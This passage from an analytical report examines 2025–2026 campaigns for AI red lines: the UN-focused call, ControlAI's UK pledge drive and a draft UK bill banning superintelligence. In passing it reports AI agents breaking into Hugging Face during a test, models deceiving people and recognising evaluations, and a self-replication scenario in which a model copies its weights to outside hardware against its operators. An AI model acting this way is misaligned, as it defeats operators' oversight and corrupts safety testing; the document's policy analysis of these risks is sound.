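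Most of these red lines restrict how people use or release AI. Only the last two come close to a halt, because they would ban developers from building certain systems. Segerie argued that a red line on self-improvement would cover the precursors of superintelligence. It might, if AI systems did the decisive research by themselves, but a company whose staff approved each step could perhaps reach superintelligence without crossing it. In the same exchange, he listed "more aggressive" lines that governments could consider, including a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus on its safety.

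### Why the text leaves the lines open

The campaign does not endorse any of the ten examples, and leaves the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Segerie defended this choice in online replies to critics in 2025, writing that putting a specific line in the text would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The core team was unsure of the wording, and he judged some versions worse than no line at all. The organisers also left out the word "extinction" because they expected it to put off most heads of state, and wrote about the loss of "meaningful human control" instead.

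This made the coalition unusually wide. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, could sign the same text as the chief scientist of a frontier AI company. The two probably agree on very little about what governments should forbid, and a diplomat cannot tell from their signatures which prohibitions either would support.

One critic told Segerie that "the central question is what are the lines!" Others saw no natural threshold for dangerous behaviour and predicted confusion later. Segerie accepted that the negotiations could be painful, but pointed out that aviation and nuclear regulators also work with somewhat arbitrary limits, such as a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. He added that a technical body could revise the details without reopening the treaty. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from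 its components and decades of operation, and nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that do not exist yet. Rival governments would also have to agree on the AI limits, whereas a national regulator can impose its own.

### Drafting a ban on self-replication

The organisers left much to the negotiators, including how to define the red line on self-replication. Developers routinely copy models between computers, and automated services start extra copies when demand is high. A treaty would have to distinguish this from the feared case, in which a system obtains the file of its own parameters, gains access to another computer with suitable chips, starts a copy there and keeps it running against its operators' wishes.

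Deciding how many of those steps should count is a political question as well as a technical one. If copying itself inside a laboratory were enough, some systems might already have crossed the red line. When a commenter raised such an experiment, Segerie accepted that self-replication was possible in principle but said that the systems of 2025 could not yet do it at full scale on the internet. If only spreading across the internet counted, inspectors might find a breach too late to contain it.

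"Explicit human authorization" is no easier to define. Negotiators would have to decide whether a person must approve every copy or could approve a whole experiment in advance. Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026) recounted that in the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into the online platform Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI. OpenAI had authorised the test but presumably not the break-in, so a single approval at the start would not settle a case like this.

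They would also need a measure of "significantly improving". Segerie suggested borrowing one from OpenAI's internal safety rules, under which a model crosses the threshold if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time one took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. An inspector would need the company's research records to set the 2024 baseline, and would know of a breach only after those months had passed.

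Then the parties would have to test for the ability. Suppose the treaty forbade any model that can replicate itself in more than 1% of attempts. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% would fail 100 times in a row about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Inspectors would need about 300 consecutive failures to be 95% confident that the rate was lower. Their result would hold only for the tools and instructions they had used, and only if the model had done its best. Bengio said in July 2026 that tests had shown that frontier models can deceive people and recognise when someone is testing them, according to dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI* (2026).

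Because the suggested red line also covers development, inspectors would have to examine unreleased models inside companies in every country that could build one. MIRI's compute limits would be easier to check. The organisers cite the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that rivals can cooperate, but that treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it. Segerie said the organisers knew this history and had included verification and enforcement in the call because of it.

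### What UN bodies can make binding

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions are recommendations except on the UN's internal business, such as the budget. The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty, but states must still ratify it. A large majority could therefore declare that self-replicating AI is unacceptable without obliging the United States or China to do anything.

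The Security Council has 15 members and far more power, because the UN Charter requires every member state to carry out its decisions. In 2004 it used Resolution 1540 to order all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. In principle, the Council could likewise order governments to stop companies from crossing a red line, and no parliament would have to ratify the order.

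However, such a decision needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). It could therefore bind China and the United States, which hold most of the world's AI computing power, only if both let it through, and either could later veto a resolution to punish its own violation. The veto does not apply to procedural matters, including whether to hold a meeting, so the Council can discuss AI much more easily than it can regulate it.

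Two votes in the General Assembly show that a majority does not guarantee the consent of the powers that matter. In late 2025 the Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, which is nearly the same as the first line in the table. The American and Chinese presidents had agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, but the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the opponents. These four countries may have disliked the wording or the forum more than the principle, but treaty negotiators would face the same objections.

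In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 members of an international scientific panel on AI. The American delegate objected that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (WTOP News, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026), but the panel went ahead because it didn't need American cooperation. Two of the call's best-known signatories joined this UN body, Ressa as a member and Bengio as co-chair.

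### From the launch to the Geneva Dialogue

Bengio presented the call to the Security Council on 24 September 2025, in a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a legally binding ban, within a year, on weapons that operate without human control. The Chinese representative said that AI must remain under human control, and the French representative said that no autonomous weapon should make life-and-death decisions.

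Segerie concluded that almost all the Council's members favoured regulation or some red lines. This was broadly true for weapons, but diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, so their statements are weak evidence that they had moved towards the campaign's newer concerns. Segerie admitted that some of the proposed lines were "pretty useless". He saw his job as directing the goodwill of officials such as Guterres, who he thought did not know much about AI, towards useful policies.

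Over the next six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries and worked with diplomats from more than twenty. Officials from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and Canada, among others, met researchers from AI companies. The organisers say the same six dangers came up "independently" each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. But all six closely match the examples on the campaign's own website, and diplomats who accept an invitation to a workshop on red lines are not a random sample. The agreement about which subjects matter is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that governments would accept the same prohibitions.

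The organisers had hoped states would endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. They held a workshop alongside the summit, but the governments' declaration did not mention risk. The organisers' next opportunity was the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. They wanted it to define clear and verifiable red lines and list them in an outcome document.

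The Dialogue was a poor fit for that task. The United Nations set it up to discuss cooperation and share good practice, and proposed four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights. Red lines were not among them, though delegates could have raised them under safety. In his opening speech, Guterres called for a legal ban on "killer robots", "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" and stricter protection for children, according to Geo News' *UN chief says world must not let AI 'vibe-code' humanity's future* (2026). So two of the ten suggested lines had the Secretary-General's support, but he was asking governments to adopt them. The next session of the Dialogue was not due until May 2027.

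### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

The campaign's language became more common at the UN in September 2026. On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines on AI in a speech to the Human Rights Council (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026).

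Two weeks later the leaders of Finland and Norway published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", backed by 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. It asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when an AI system crosses a defined capability threshold. No other proposal from serving leaders came as close to the campaign's idea, but it named no thresholds, and crossing one would lead to a meeting rather than a prohibition. The American, Chinese, British and French leaders did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

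On 23 September the French foreign minister chaired a Security Council meeting that heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. *AI leaders to brief UN*, a Reuters report published beforehand in the Straits Times, quoted an unnamed European diplomat as saying the main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI slipping out of control.

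Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that rival countries had cooperated on powerful technologies before. The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* also quoted Amodei's warning that poorly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole".

Amodei was the more specific of the two. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he wanted agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and a system for reporting serious incidents across borders. The ban is a red line in the campaign's sense. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to develop such weapons by any means, so a new agreement would add the most if it made governments control what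 companies' models can help private individuals do.

Both men had called for slower AI development earlier that month, but in the reported remarks neither asked the Council to forbid superintelligence. Their appearance still helped treaty advocates, because a warning about loss of control is harder to dismiss when it comes from people who sell the technology. It did not change the votes, and a briefing does not oblige the Council to decide anything. The American representative opposed a global regulator, while China's ambassador favoured stronger regulation and international cooperation.

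Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' words the next day, but wrote in *Statement* (2026) that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

### The end-of-2026 deadline

In early December 2026, less than a month before the campaign's deadline, governments had neither agreed on any red lines nor opened treaty negotiations, the organisers' more modest goal. On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That timetable runs to November 2027, nearly eleven months past the deadline, and his own term ends in December 2026. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) quotes his closing appeal for states to "begin discussions",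 which suggests that they had not left Geneva with a list of red lines to negotiate from.

On 24 November a General Assembly committee backed a Russian resolution supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. It was not the resolution the organisers wanted. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reported that it left out military AI and would go to the full Assembly in December. The vote was far closer than the one on the panel in February, though this may have been due more to the sponsors, who included Belarus and North Korea, than to the content. The campaign had found most sympathy on autonomous weapons, but UN talks on regulating AI weapons had apparently slipped to 2028, according to a brief mention in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

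In an account written before the Geneva meeting, the organisers described their progress favourably. They cited "sustained momentum", agreement at their workshops and political leaders who they said supported binding international guardrails, including US Vice President Vance. The claim about Vance is hard to reconcile with the American votes at the UN. Segerie had set a lower standard for success in 2025. Replying to a critic who had become less confident that the project was good, he said that some 300 media reports of Nobel laureates wanting global AI regulation were "already pretty good, even if the policy never gets realized".

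Some of the criticism applies to the UN more than to the campaign. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, observed after the 2025 debate that AI develops faster than diplomats can reach consensus. In a report carried by the Express Tribune, AFP described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

It is hard to say how much of the UN's activity in 2026 the campaign caused. Türk used the campaign's language, and Bengio presented its message to the Security Council. But the 22 leaders gave other reasons for their appeal. They cited warnings from scientists and company executives, and AI systems that had recently evaded test safeguards and gained access to real computer systems.

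## ControlAI's pledge campaign in the UK Parliament

ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's campaign group in London, asked ordinary members of the UK's legislatures, one at a time, to sign a statement about superintelligence, whereas the organisers of the red lines call worked mainly with diplomats and well-known public figures. By 5 May 2026, 125 members had signed.

ControlAI began in October 2023 and ran three campaigns in quick succession, including one against deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people). Since the end of 2024, its staff have worked only on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out the group's strategy of the same name. Under the plan, campaigners should first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that could lead to it. The group's own proposals include bans on deliberately developing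 superintelligence and on precursors such as automated AI research, and licences for advanced AI. Campaigners should then explain the danger to everyone with a part in democratic decisions, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a public position.

ControlAI wants countries to adopt these measures at home first and then build enough pressure for an international treaty, whereas MIRI's draft agreement starts with a deal between the United States and China. ControlAI's plan is also deliberately public. *Designing the DIP*, published by ControlAI, argues that because everyone can see each new supporter, each one encourages others to join.

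### From a cold email to a bill

The campaign has five steps: cold contact, a briefing, a request to sign, a public statement and parliamentary action. ControlAI's staff compare it to a sales funnel, in which fewer people remain at each step, and try to increase the share of people who continue from one step to the next.

ControlAI began without contacts in Parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how the group made them. García Martínez, who leads its work with UK legislators, first looked for those with an interest in AI. This was slow, and cold emails to legislators without a known interest worked better than she had expected. She wrote again to people who did not answer, since a reply often depends on whose message is at the top of the inbox that day. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask for an introduction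 to a colleague.

A briefing takes about 45 minutes. Most of the politicians she met knew AI only from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT, and their few assistants had little time to research it. She opens with a 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, rather than with her own opinion that AI could kill everyone. In the statement, prominent scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She lets the politician read the list of names, then explains why developers do not fully understand the systems they train. She also points out that the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft must show that their products are safe before anyone uses them.

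Some politicians suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez replies that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

At the end of the briefing, staff ask the politician to sign the campaign's statement. They later encourage signatories to speak publicly, but count a speech, article or major interview only if it explicitly mentions extinction risk or the prevention of superintelligence. The last step is for legislators to use the powers of their office. British signatories have taken part in two House of Lords debates and have proposed an amendment on emergency shutdowns and a bill to ban superintelligence.

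### What the signatories agreed to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It praises specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine, but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the UK to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

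The statement is less radical than the word "extinction" suggests. Signatories affirm that experts have warned of extinction, which is a matter of record, but do not have to agree with the experts. The only claim they make themselves is the security warning. They also ask the government to regulate, as Labour had promised before the 2024 election. The statement does not mention a treaty or a ban, or specify what the regulation should require, so a legislator who wanted only safety tests and licences could sign it.

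The pledge's text leaves supporters room for interpretation. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer and one of the campaign's most active supporters, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean the government recognising superintelligence as a security threat and putting "guardrails" in place, but also investing seriously in Britain's own AI. She called global regulation an urgent goal but did not define success as a ban.

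ControlAI's staff kept the word "extinction" in the pledge against advice. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalled that the MPs and assistants who first saw the text all predicted that nobody would sign it. The organisers of the red lines call had avoided the word, but ControlAI's experience suggests that it need not put off backbenchers, at least when the text attributes the warning to experts. That experience is weaker evidence about heads of government, who have more to lose.

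As legislators became more familiar with the subject, staff moved the conversation towards a prohibition. Signing the pledge was therefore meant to begin a longer relationship, and the number of signatures is not a count of the British politicians who want a treaty.

### How the campaign reached 125 names

lgonza and a co-writer published the most detailed assessment of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. They reported that 93 of the 125 signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and that 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 employees, of whom about three worked on UK legislators. The campaign gained about 94 signatures a year, or about 31 for each of those three employees.

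The total may include some politicians who left office soon after the count. Of the 32 signatories from devolved legislatures, 25 sat in the Scottish and Welsh parliaments, which both held elections two days later. The evaluators calculated the rate over sixteen months from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024 and the systematic effort to November. Counting from September lowers the rate from 94 a year to about 75.

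ControlAI staff held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed the pledge after a meeting. In May 2025 the figure was one in three, so the briefings seem to have become more persuasive, or the campaign more respectable. Neither figure includes politicians who ignored the emails, and those who agreed to a 45-minute meeting were probably more open to the campaign's message than those who did not.

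At a rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so, more than a third of the total, presumably came from people who signed by email or before their meeting. lgonza and their co-author attribute only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from the public, although ControlAI's British subscribers had sent more than 10,000. That is an average of at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two briefings.

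Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. Some ControlAI staff founded the group and belong to it. ControlAI also supplied much of the data, and its staff could comment on a draft. The evaluators disclosed all this and invited criticism. They concluded that further funding for the campaign would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. That conclusion goes well beyond their evidence, because they measured how quickly a small staff collected signatures but not how much a signature reduces the risk.

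### Comparison with other British campaigns

The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns. Two of them, Zero Hour and the Big Ask, were about climate law, and a third, the People's Pledge, sought a referendum on EU membership. The others were the Conservative Environment Network, the Net Zero Scrutiny Group of Conservative MPs, a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge for local councillors, a Greenpeace drive to recruit climate-minded voters, and the development charity Results UK.

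Zero Hour's campaign is the most similar to ControlAI's. Since 2020 this small organisation has asked legislators to back a Climate and Nature Bill, and its roughly 75,000 registered supporters lobby their own MPs. In about five and a half years it gained the backing of more than 192 MPs and 54 peers, or about 45 legislators a year, roughly half ControlAI's rate.

Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, a campaign for a binding climate law, in May 2005 with the musician Thom Yorke. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs to demand the law, and more than 100 organisations joined the coalition. Eventually 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, signed an early day motion, a formal statement of opinion that carries almost no political risk for those who sign. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

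lgonza and the co-writer concluded that only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask had recruited as fast as ControlAI. But they counted peers and devolved legislators for ControlAI, while their figures for those two campaigns include only MPs. A count of MPs alone gives a different picture.

| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | A statement on AI risk and regulation | about 46 | 16 months | 35 |
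| Zero Hour | A specific climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A motion for a binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | at least 118 |

The Big Ask's rate is a minimum, because its three and a half years include the time Parliament took to pass the law. By this measure, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and far slower than the other two. ControlAI's advantage per staff member is also doubtful. Zero Hour gained 45 legislators a year with one or two people on parliamentary work, or between 22 and 45 per person, and ControlAI's 31 per person falls within that range.

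The comparison still reflects well on ControlAI, because three people recruited MPs at the same pace as Zero Hour on a subject most MPs had never considered. Zero Hour started after Parliament had passed the Climate Change Act, set a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. When ControlAI started, the evaluators could find only one serving legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu.

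The evaluators chose eight campaigns to compare with ControlAI's, aiming for a variety of methods and sizes, and describe them all as well known and relatively successful. This holds ControlAI to a high standard, but the comparison cannot show what an ordinary campaign achieves because it includes no failed ones. It is also limited because the campaigns asked for very different things. Greenpeace collected promises from voters, and the Conservative Environment Network asked MPs only to join a group with broad principles. The evaluators rated ControlAI's request as demanding, but its statement names no bill, so it arguably commits an MP to less than Zero Hour's request did.

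Zero Hour and the Big Ask also show that signatures and laws are only loosely connected. MPs adjourned the debate on Zero Hour's Climate and Nature Bill in January 2025, and the bill stalled despite its long list of supporters. The Big Ask succeeded with signatures that required less commitment from MPs, but by then David Cameron, the leader of the opposition, had taken up its demand, which gave the government a reason to act before he did. The evaluators list the gap between sign-ups and policy as a limitation and note that many campaigns stall at that stage.

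### What ministers heard

AI companies met ministers far more often than ControlAI, whose staff were meeting backbenchers. The evaluators found at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry in official records from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, 314 of the 350 ministerial meetings on AI were with industry, or about five a week. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 of them.

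lgonza and the co-writer acknowledge that ministerial meetings and backbench briefings are not the same thing, and that a minister who meets a company is not necessarily under undue influence. Many of the 530 meetings presumably concerned investment, data centres or the use of AI in public services, and had little to do with superintelligence. The figures are better evidence of access. The ministers who would have to negotiate a treaty heard from the industry every working day and almost never from the people who wanted one.

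ControlAI says that its staff have also briefed the Prime Minister's office, where they presented a draft bill. The Direct Institutional Plan lists the executive among the people to convince, but the campaign had made much less progress with it than with Parliament.

### Eight more years to a majority

About 46 MPs signed the pledge in 16 months, or roughly 2.9 a month. A Commons majority is 326 of 650 seats, so ControlAI would need 280 more. At the same rate, that would take about eight more years, until mid-2034. A general election is due by August 2029, and ControlAI would have to replace every signatory who retired or lost their seat. For comparison, the Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs before the 2024 election to 49 after it.

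The number of available MPs is an even tighter limit. If 48.5% of briefings lead to a signature, the 280 signatures needed for a majority would require about 577 briefings, and only 604 MPs had not signed. More than a hundred of them are ministers or ministers' parliamentary aides, who cannot publicly support a demand that the government has not accepted. Staff would have to brief nearly all the others and persuade considerably more than half of them to sign.

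Signatures from 326 MPs on ControlAI's statement would show that most MPs wanted binding regulation, but ministers could still decline to propose a treaty. In Britain, ministers negotiate and sign treaties without needing a vote in Parliament beforehand. MPs can then object to ratification and delay it.

### Signatures as a way to find champions

In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour acknowledge that the executive conducts national security negotiations. But they argue that governments rarely take bold positions by themselves and respond to colleagues, the news, legislators and voters, so an international ban can become a priority if enough of these sources say the same thing. ControlAI does not expect signatures alone to secure a ban, but each one shows other politicians that the issue is respectable and gives staff a way to measure progress.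 Once it had enough signatures, ControlAI also began counting public declarations, of which it had 21 in Britain. It next wanted to promote bills and amendments and to approach the executive.

If this account is right, some signatories should act on their own, each new supporter should be easier to win than the last, and ministers should eventually change their position.

The evidence for the first of these is fairly good. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind both the shutdown amendment and the bill, was already a supporter when he proposed them. Hunt, whose article called for a British-led moratorium, had signed too. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, sent a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban and seek an international agreement. This was a much stronger request than the statement's, though the letter had fewer names than the 93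 at Westminster who had signed the statement by May. Stan (2026) named several of the letter's signatories in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, and at least four (John McDonnell, Zac Goldsmith, Arlene Foster and Robin Butler) had signed the earlier statement.

Even if a different person made each of the 21 declarations, only about one signatory in six had spoken out. Some of the most prominent signatories had also worked on AI policy before ControlAI approached anyone. Viscount Camrose had been the minister for AI, and Lord Clement-Jones had chaired a Lords committee on it. People like them may have signed because they were already interested in the issue. A better test would compare what legislators said in Parliament before and after their briefing with what similar, unbriefed colleagues said over the same period. Official transcripts would make this possible,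 but the evaluators did not attempt it.

García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that growth had become "non-linear" after 40 to 50 supporters, because signatories introduced their colleagues and meetings were easier to arrange, but the published totals do not suggest that recruitment was accelerating. The campaign passed 100 names in December 2025, after about a year by the evaluators' dating, which is more than eight a month. It added about 25 more over the next five months, or five a month. At that slower rate it would have had about 140 by late August 2026, but ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page still gave the number as "over 125" that month, the same figure Ahmed had reported in July. The rounded figure may hide some new names, and staff may have spent the summer on the bill and the letter.

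As of September 2026, there was no evidence that ministers had changed their position. When the campaign passed 100 names, a government spokesperson answered that AI "is already regulated in the UK", according to The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*. The government replied to the September letter that a ban was not the right approach. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted after Burnham took office that even the binding regulation the statement asks for had not appeared.

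Miotti and his co-authors posted their plan on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, under the title *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. One commenter warned that politicians may be good at "saying reassuring things" while keeping those words entirely separate from what they do. Another feared that raising awareness could make matters worse, because Elon Musk had helped to found OpenAI out of worry about AI, and governments that came to see AI as a superweapon might race to build it. ControlAI's staff replied that entrepreneurs start companies anyway, whereas decisions in a democracy depend on many people, which should favour caution if those people understand the danger. Several readers also objected to the 10% figure, which the authors admitted was mostly a gut feeling.

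Britain's G20 plan of December 2026 is the first government decision that might support the campaign's account. The AI incidents of that summer could also explain it, so before crediting the signatures one would want ministers or officials to name pressure from legislators among their reasons. Darren Jones, a Labour MP who was not among the supporters listed on ControlAI's website in May, wrote to the Prime Minister after those incidents urging UN intervention against unsafe development of superintelligence.

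## The UK bill to ban superintelligence

Signing ControlAI's statement committed legislators to very little, but in 2026 some signatories began to use parliamentary procedures. They held a debate on an international moratorium, proposed an emergency power to shut down data centres and, on 8 September, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The government rejected all three proposals.

### A moratorium in the House of Lords

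On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) gives the transcript of the debate that followed, which lasted about an hour. Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support and compared the task to that of the Warnock committee, which studied fertility research in the 1980s. The committee proposed barring experiments on human embryos older than 14 days, at a time when scientists could keep one alive for only two days. Hunt argued that Britain had gained a competitive advantage by settling the question early and could do so again.

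The comparison is a better argument for early rules than for a treaty. Parliament could enforce the 14-day limit by itself, and a foreign laboratory that ignored it posed no danger to Britain.

Ten peers spoke before the minister. Five wanted a moratorium, and the other five either opposed one or doubted that it could work. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but saw no chance of one in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, thought it unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. He also asked the government to consult on regulation and to weigh whether to legally require companies to open their models to the institute, which could test them only if the companies agreed.

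Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, worried most about a "one-sided moratorium". He said North Korea had built nuclear weapons even though they need huge, visible plants, and superintelligence would be much easier to hide. Part of this objection did not apply to Hunt's request, which was for an international moratorium. Markham's point about hiding is also weaker for the frontier models of 2026, because training them takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but it would become stronger if better algorithms let small groups train comparable models.

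Lord Clement-Jones cited the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer and said every country had signed it within two years. In fact, about two dozen countries signed at the start, and the last states did not join until 2009. This history may help treaty advocates more than his version, since it shows that an agreement can start with few countries. However, the first signatories included the United States, then one of the largest producers of those chemicals.

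Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who replied for the government, did not mention a moratorium. She said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. She did not directly answer Clement-Jones's earlier objection that nobody can regulate the use of a system that is cleverer than the regulator. She listed Britain's international work, including a ten-country network on testing AI and the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, but nothing on her list would limit how capable a model may become. She said she was "unable to speculate" about new laws. She concluded that Britain's resilience depended on "our being competitive in an AI-enabled world", which is close to the opposite of Hunt's case. Five days later a minister told peers that the government would legislate "where necessary" but without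 "stifling innovation", according to Westminster Brief (2026).

### The emergency shutdown clause

In March, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, proposed a narrower measure, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), had the support of more than ten MPs from several parties. It would have let a minister order UK data centres to shut down in an emergency, as a last resort. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* gives another reason for the clause, which is that it might put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The definition covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because the conditions are joined by "and", a system would presumably have to meet all three.

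The Commons evidently did not adopt the clause, because in July Sobel was urging the House of Lords to take it forward in the autumn. Members of the Lords did propose similar powers, some of which covered switching off AI systems as well as buildings. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it told the BBC that the UK cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. The Lords can amend a bill against the government's wishes, but a government with a Commons majority can usually reverse the change.

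The Cabinet Office was right that a British switch could not stop a model with copies in other countries. But the switch could stop an attack run from a data centre in Slough, which was closer to what Sobel had proposed.

### ControlAI's draft

ControlAI had meanwhile written a complete bill of 42 sections with the help of Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a UK ban as "a first step toward an international agreement". The text of the bill, titled *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, was in circulation by May 2026.

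The bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the UK because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition doesn't mention intelligence, which avoids the problem of measuring it but changes which systems are banned. A system that surpassed every scientist would be legal if it could not overcome the authorities, while a specialised hacking program that could disable police networks might be illegal, even if a person directed it. Parliament and the courts are not on the list, so a system able to subvert only those would apparently be legal.

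The draft would make it a crime to develop a superintelligence intentionally, to deploy or operate one, or to take part in work with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. Developers could not argue in their defence that they meant to do good, had followed an industry code or were doing the work as a side project of other research. The ban would also bind the Crown, so the government could not build a superintelligence either.

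Much of the draft deals with precursors, the inputs and abilities that could lead to superintelligence.

| Type of precursor | Examples the minister would have to specify | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity for AI | Designated suppliers must record their customers and report large users |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers must take precautions against material improvement |
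| Accelerants | Automated AI research | No one may intentionally engage in it |

Unlike MIRI's draft agreement, ControlAI's draft bill sets no ceiling on training compute. The minister would instead write detailed regulations, explain to Parliament how each precaution reduces the risk, and review that explanation at least every six months. The precautions would have to include filtering the training data and not rewarding a model for dangerous behaviour. They would also have to cover abilities that carry over into dangerous ones. Programming is an example, because a model that writes better code will probably find more weaknesses in other people's code. Depending on the regulations, the bill could therefore stop most work in Britain on more capable general-purpose models, and not only work on superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

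The rule on automated research applies only if the AI shapes the goals or methods of the research without a person approving them before each important stage. As with the red line on self-improvement, a company could stay within the law by having staff approve the AI's proposals, and the approvals could become a formality.

### Penalties, inspections and the duty to negotiate

An individual who broke the main ban could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could face a fine of £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million for every day the offence continued. A court would normally have to order the destruction of the model, its code and the equipment used to make it.

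Inspectors could enter business premises, demand records and test a system without letting the company watch. The minister could suspend an activity, or issue an emergency direction that restricted a system for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no law. A national government can act faster than the two-power Council in MIRI's agreement, but only within its borders. ControlAI's draft exempts activities carried out wholly outside the UK.

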